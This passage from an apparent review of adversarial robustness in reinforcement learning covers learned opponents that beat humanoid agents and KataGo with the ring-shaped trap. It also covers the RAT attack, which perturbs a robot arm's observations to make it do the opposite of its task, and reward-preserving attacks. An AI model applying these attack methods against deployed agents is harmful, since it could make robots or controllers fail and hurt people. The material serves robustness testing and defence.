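Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that compete against each other. The victims had learned by playing against copies of themselves, which should have prepared them for many opponents. The researchers fixed the victims' weights and trained new opponents solely to beat them. These opponents won reliably by putting their bodies in positions that disrupted the victims' behaviour, rather than by playing the game well. Their movements looked random and uncoordinated.

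The same approach works against programs far stronger than any human. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, playing at superhuman settings. Their best-known strategy gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the strategy and beat KataGo with it without computer help.

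In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made examples of the losing positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them. Most of the successful new strategies were variations on the same ring-shaped trap.

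KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this problem, and even a perfect observation-robustness score would not have done so. To find it, a tester has to train an opponent against the finished program, as with learned attacks on observations.

### Harm that the reward does not record

Every measure so far has used the agent's reward to judge the damage. But reward may leave out the outcome people most want to avoid. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker who minimises the reward keeps the robot away from the coins. If each coin is worth 1 point and the reward ignores the bomb, this attack leaves the robot with 0 points. An attack that lets the robot collect three coins and then steers it into the bomb leaves it with 3 points, so it looks less harmful when judged by reward.

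A tester who can put a number on the harm h at each step can measure it directly:

H_wc = max_ν E[ h₀ + h₁ + … + h_T ], where ν is any attacker within the budget

Finding this attacker again means solving a decision process, in which the attacker maximizes harm instead of the negative of the agent's reward. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this result for a general reward chosen by the attacker. Methods such as SA-RL can therefore search for the worst harm as well as the lowest reward.

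Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to define with a formula. RAT, the attack that Bai and colleagues designed, learns its target from comparisons between pairs of short clips. It has three parts, which train together:

- An "intention policy" learns to behave in the way that the comparisons favour.
- An attacking network perturbs the agent's observations so that the agent imitates the intention policy.
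- A weighting function gives more importance to the states that matter most for the attack.

In four tests, a robot arm had learned one action, such as opening a window, and the attacker tried to make it do the opposite. RAT succeeded in 92% to 99% of episodes. In four others, the attacker tried to make the arm move objects to the wrong place, and RAT succeeded in 72.5% to 91%. SA-RL did better in one of these, with 99% against RAT's 72.5%, when it had direct access to a reward for the attacker's goal. A program, not people, supplied the comparisons in these tests, so the results do not show how well RAT copes with inconsistent human judgements.

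Bai and colleagues also retrained SA-RL and PA-AD for the attacker's goal, so their comparison shows which attack best causes a chosen behaviour. It does not measure how often an ordinary attack on reward fails to reveal serious harm.

Chen and colleagues found a clear case of harm that reward does not reveal, with no attacker trying to cause it. Two agents learned to open a drawer with a robot arm, and both reached 99.6% performance, but one stayed within the safety limit for its joints in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

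### Is the worst case the right target?

Measuring the worst case is most important when someone is trying to cause it. A weakness that appears in one in a million normal games hardly affects the average, but an opponent who knows about it can use it every time. The Go results show that this is a practical concern. The worst case also matters for safety, because a high average does not make up for a crash. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of an aircraft controller, which has to work across different configurations and weather conditions without retraining.

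One objection is that an attack may make the task impossible for any agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can lose most of its information for a while and still recover. On the bridge, the same loss makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. A robust agent should take another route if one exists. If the bridge is the only route, every agent gets a low worst-case reward, and the score no longer separates good agents from bad ones.

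The low score is still correct for a deployed agent, since the robot will fall whether or not a better agent exists. But someone who wants to improve the agent also needs to know the best reward any agent could earn under attack. In the earlier gridworld, an agent with memory did well against the same attacker, so the memoryless agent's failure was avoidable. In large tasks, the best defence is usually too hard to find, so a tester may be unable to tell whether a failure was avoidable.

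Another objection is that preparing an agent for the worst case lowers its reward in normal conditions. In the RRLS tests, RARL did better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average. The cautious Q-learning agent that wandered around a small grid until time ran out is a more extreme example.

Li and colleagues argue that this conflict is mostly avoidable for small observation changes. They consider only perturbations that leave the best action the same:

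B*(s) = { ŝ in B(s) : the best action in state ŝ is also the best action in state s }

If the attacker must stay within B*(s), the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack, because the right action for the false observation is also the right action for the true state. Li and colleagues argue that in complex tasks with small budgets, the excluded perturbations affect only a tiny share of states.

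The argument depends on that assumption. A difference of one grey level in an Atari game rarely changes which move is best, but an error of one square in the gridworld's reported position often does. A larger budget also makes the excluded cases more common. Clean reward and robustness may therefore be compatible at a budget of 1/255 but conflict when a position sensor can be badly wrong.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

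Reward-preserving attacks, which Schott and three co-workers proposed in January 2026, address the problem of impossible tasks. The idea is to weaken an attack wherever it would leave the agent with too little to gain. An attack ξ preserves a fraction α of the reward if, for every state s and action a:

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · ( Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) )

Each Q is the highest value any agent could achieve under the attack ξ, under the worst attack, or with no attack. Suppose this value is 100 with no attack and 20 under the worst attack. With α = 0.6, the attack must leave an achievable value of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. With α = 0 the attacker has no extra restriction, and with α = 1 the attack cannot reduce the achievable value at all.

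α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. An agent switches to a safer action roughly when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean value. At α = 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, so giving up 10 points in normal play is worthwhile only if it saves more than 15 in the worst case. In a small gridworld with altered physics, an agent trained for the worst case avoided the path to the goal altogether, while an agent trained with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

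Nobody can compute the three optimal values for large tasks, so the method learns to estimate how much reward a slowly updated copy of the agent would keep at each attack size. At each step, it finds the largest size that should preserve enough reward, then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit. The guarantee that the task stays solvable is therefore only approximate.

The tests used a SAC agent on HalfCheetah, with perturbed observations and three training runs per setting. Agents trained against one fixed attack size resisted that size but did poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes protected against a wider range. The agent trained with α = 0.6 did better still, both without an attack and at every attack size tested.

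*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives promising evidence for a training method, but the evidence comes from one robot, and the main comparison uses the same one-step gradient attack for training and testing. The paper reports similar patterns with other attacks and leaves changed physics to future work.

A test with a reward-preserving attack would measure something narrower than R_wc does. It could show whether an agent succeeds when success is still possible, which is useful for comparing agents, but not how the agent performs against a determined opponent, who has no reason to leave the task solvable.
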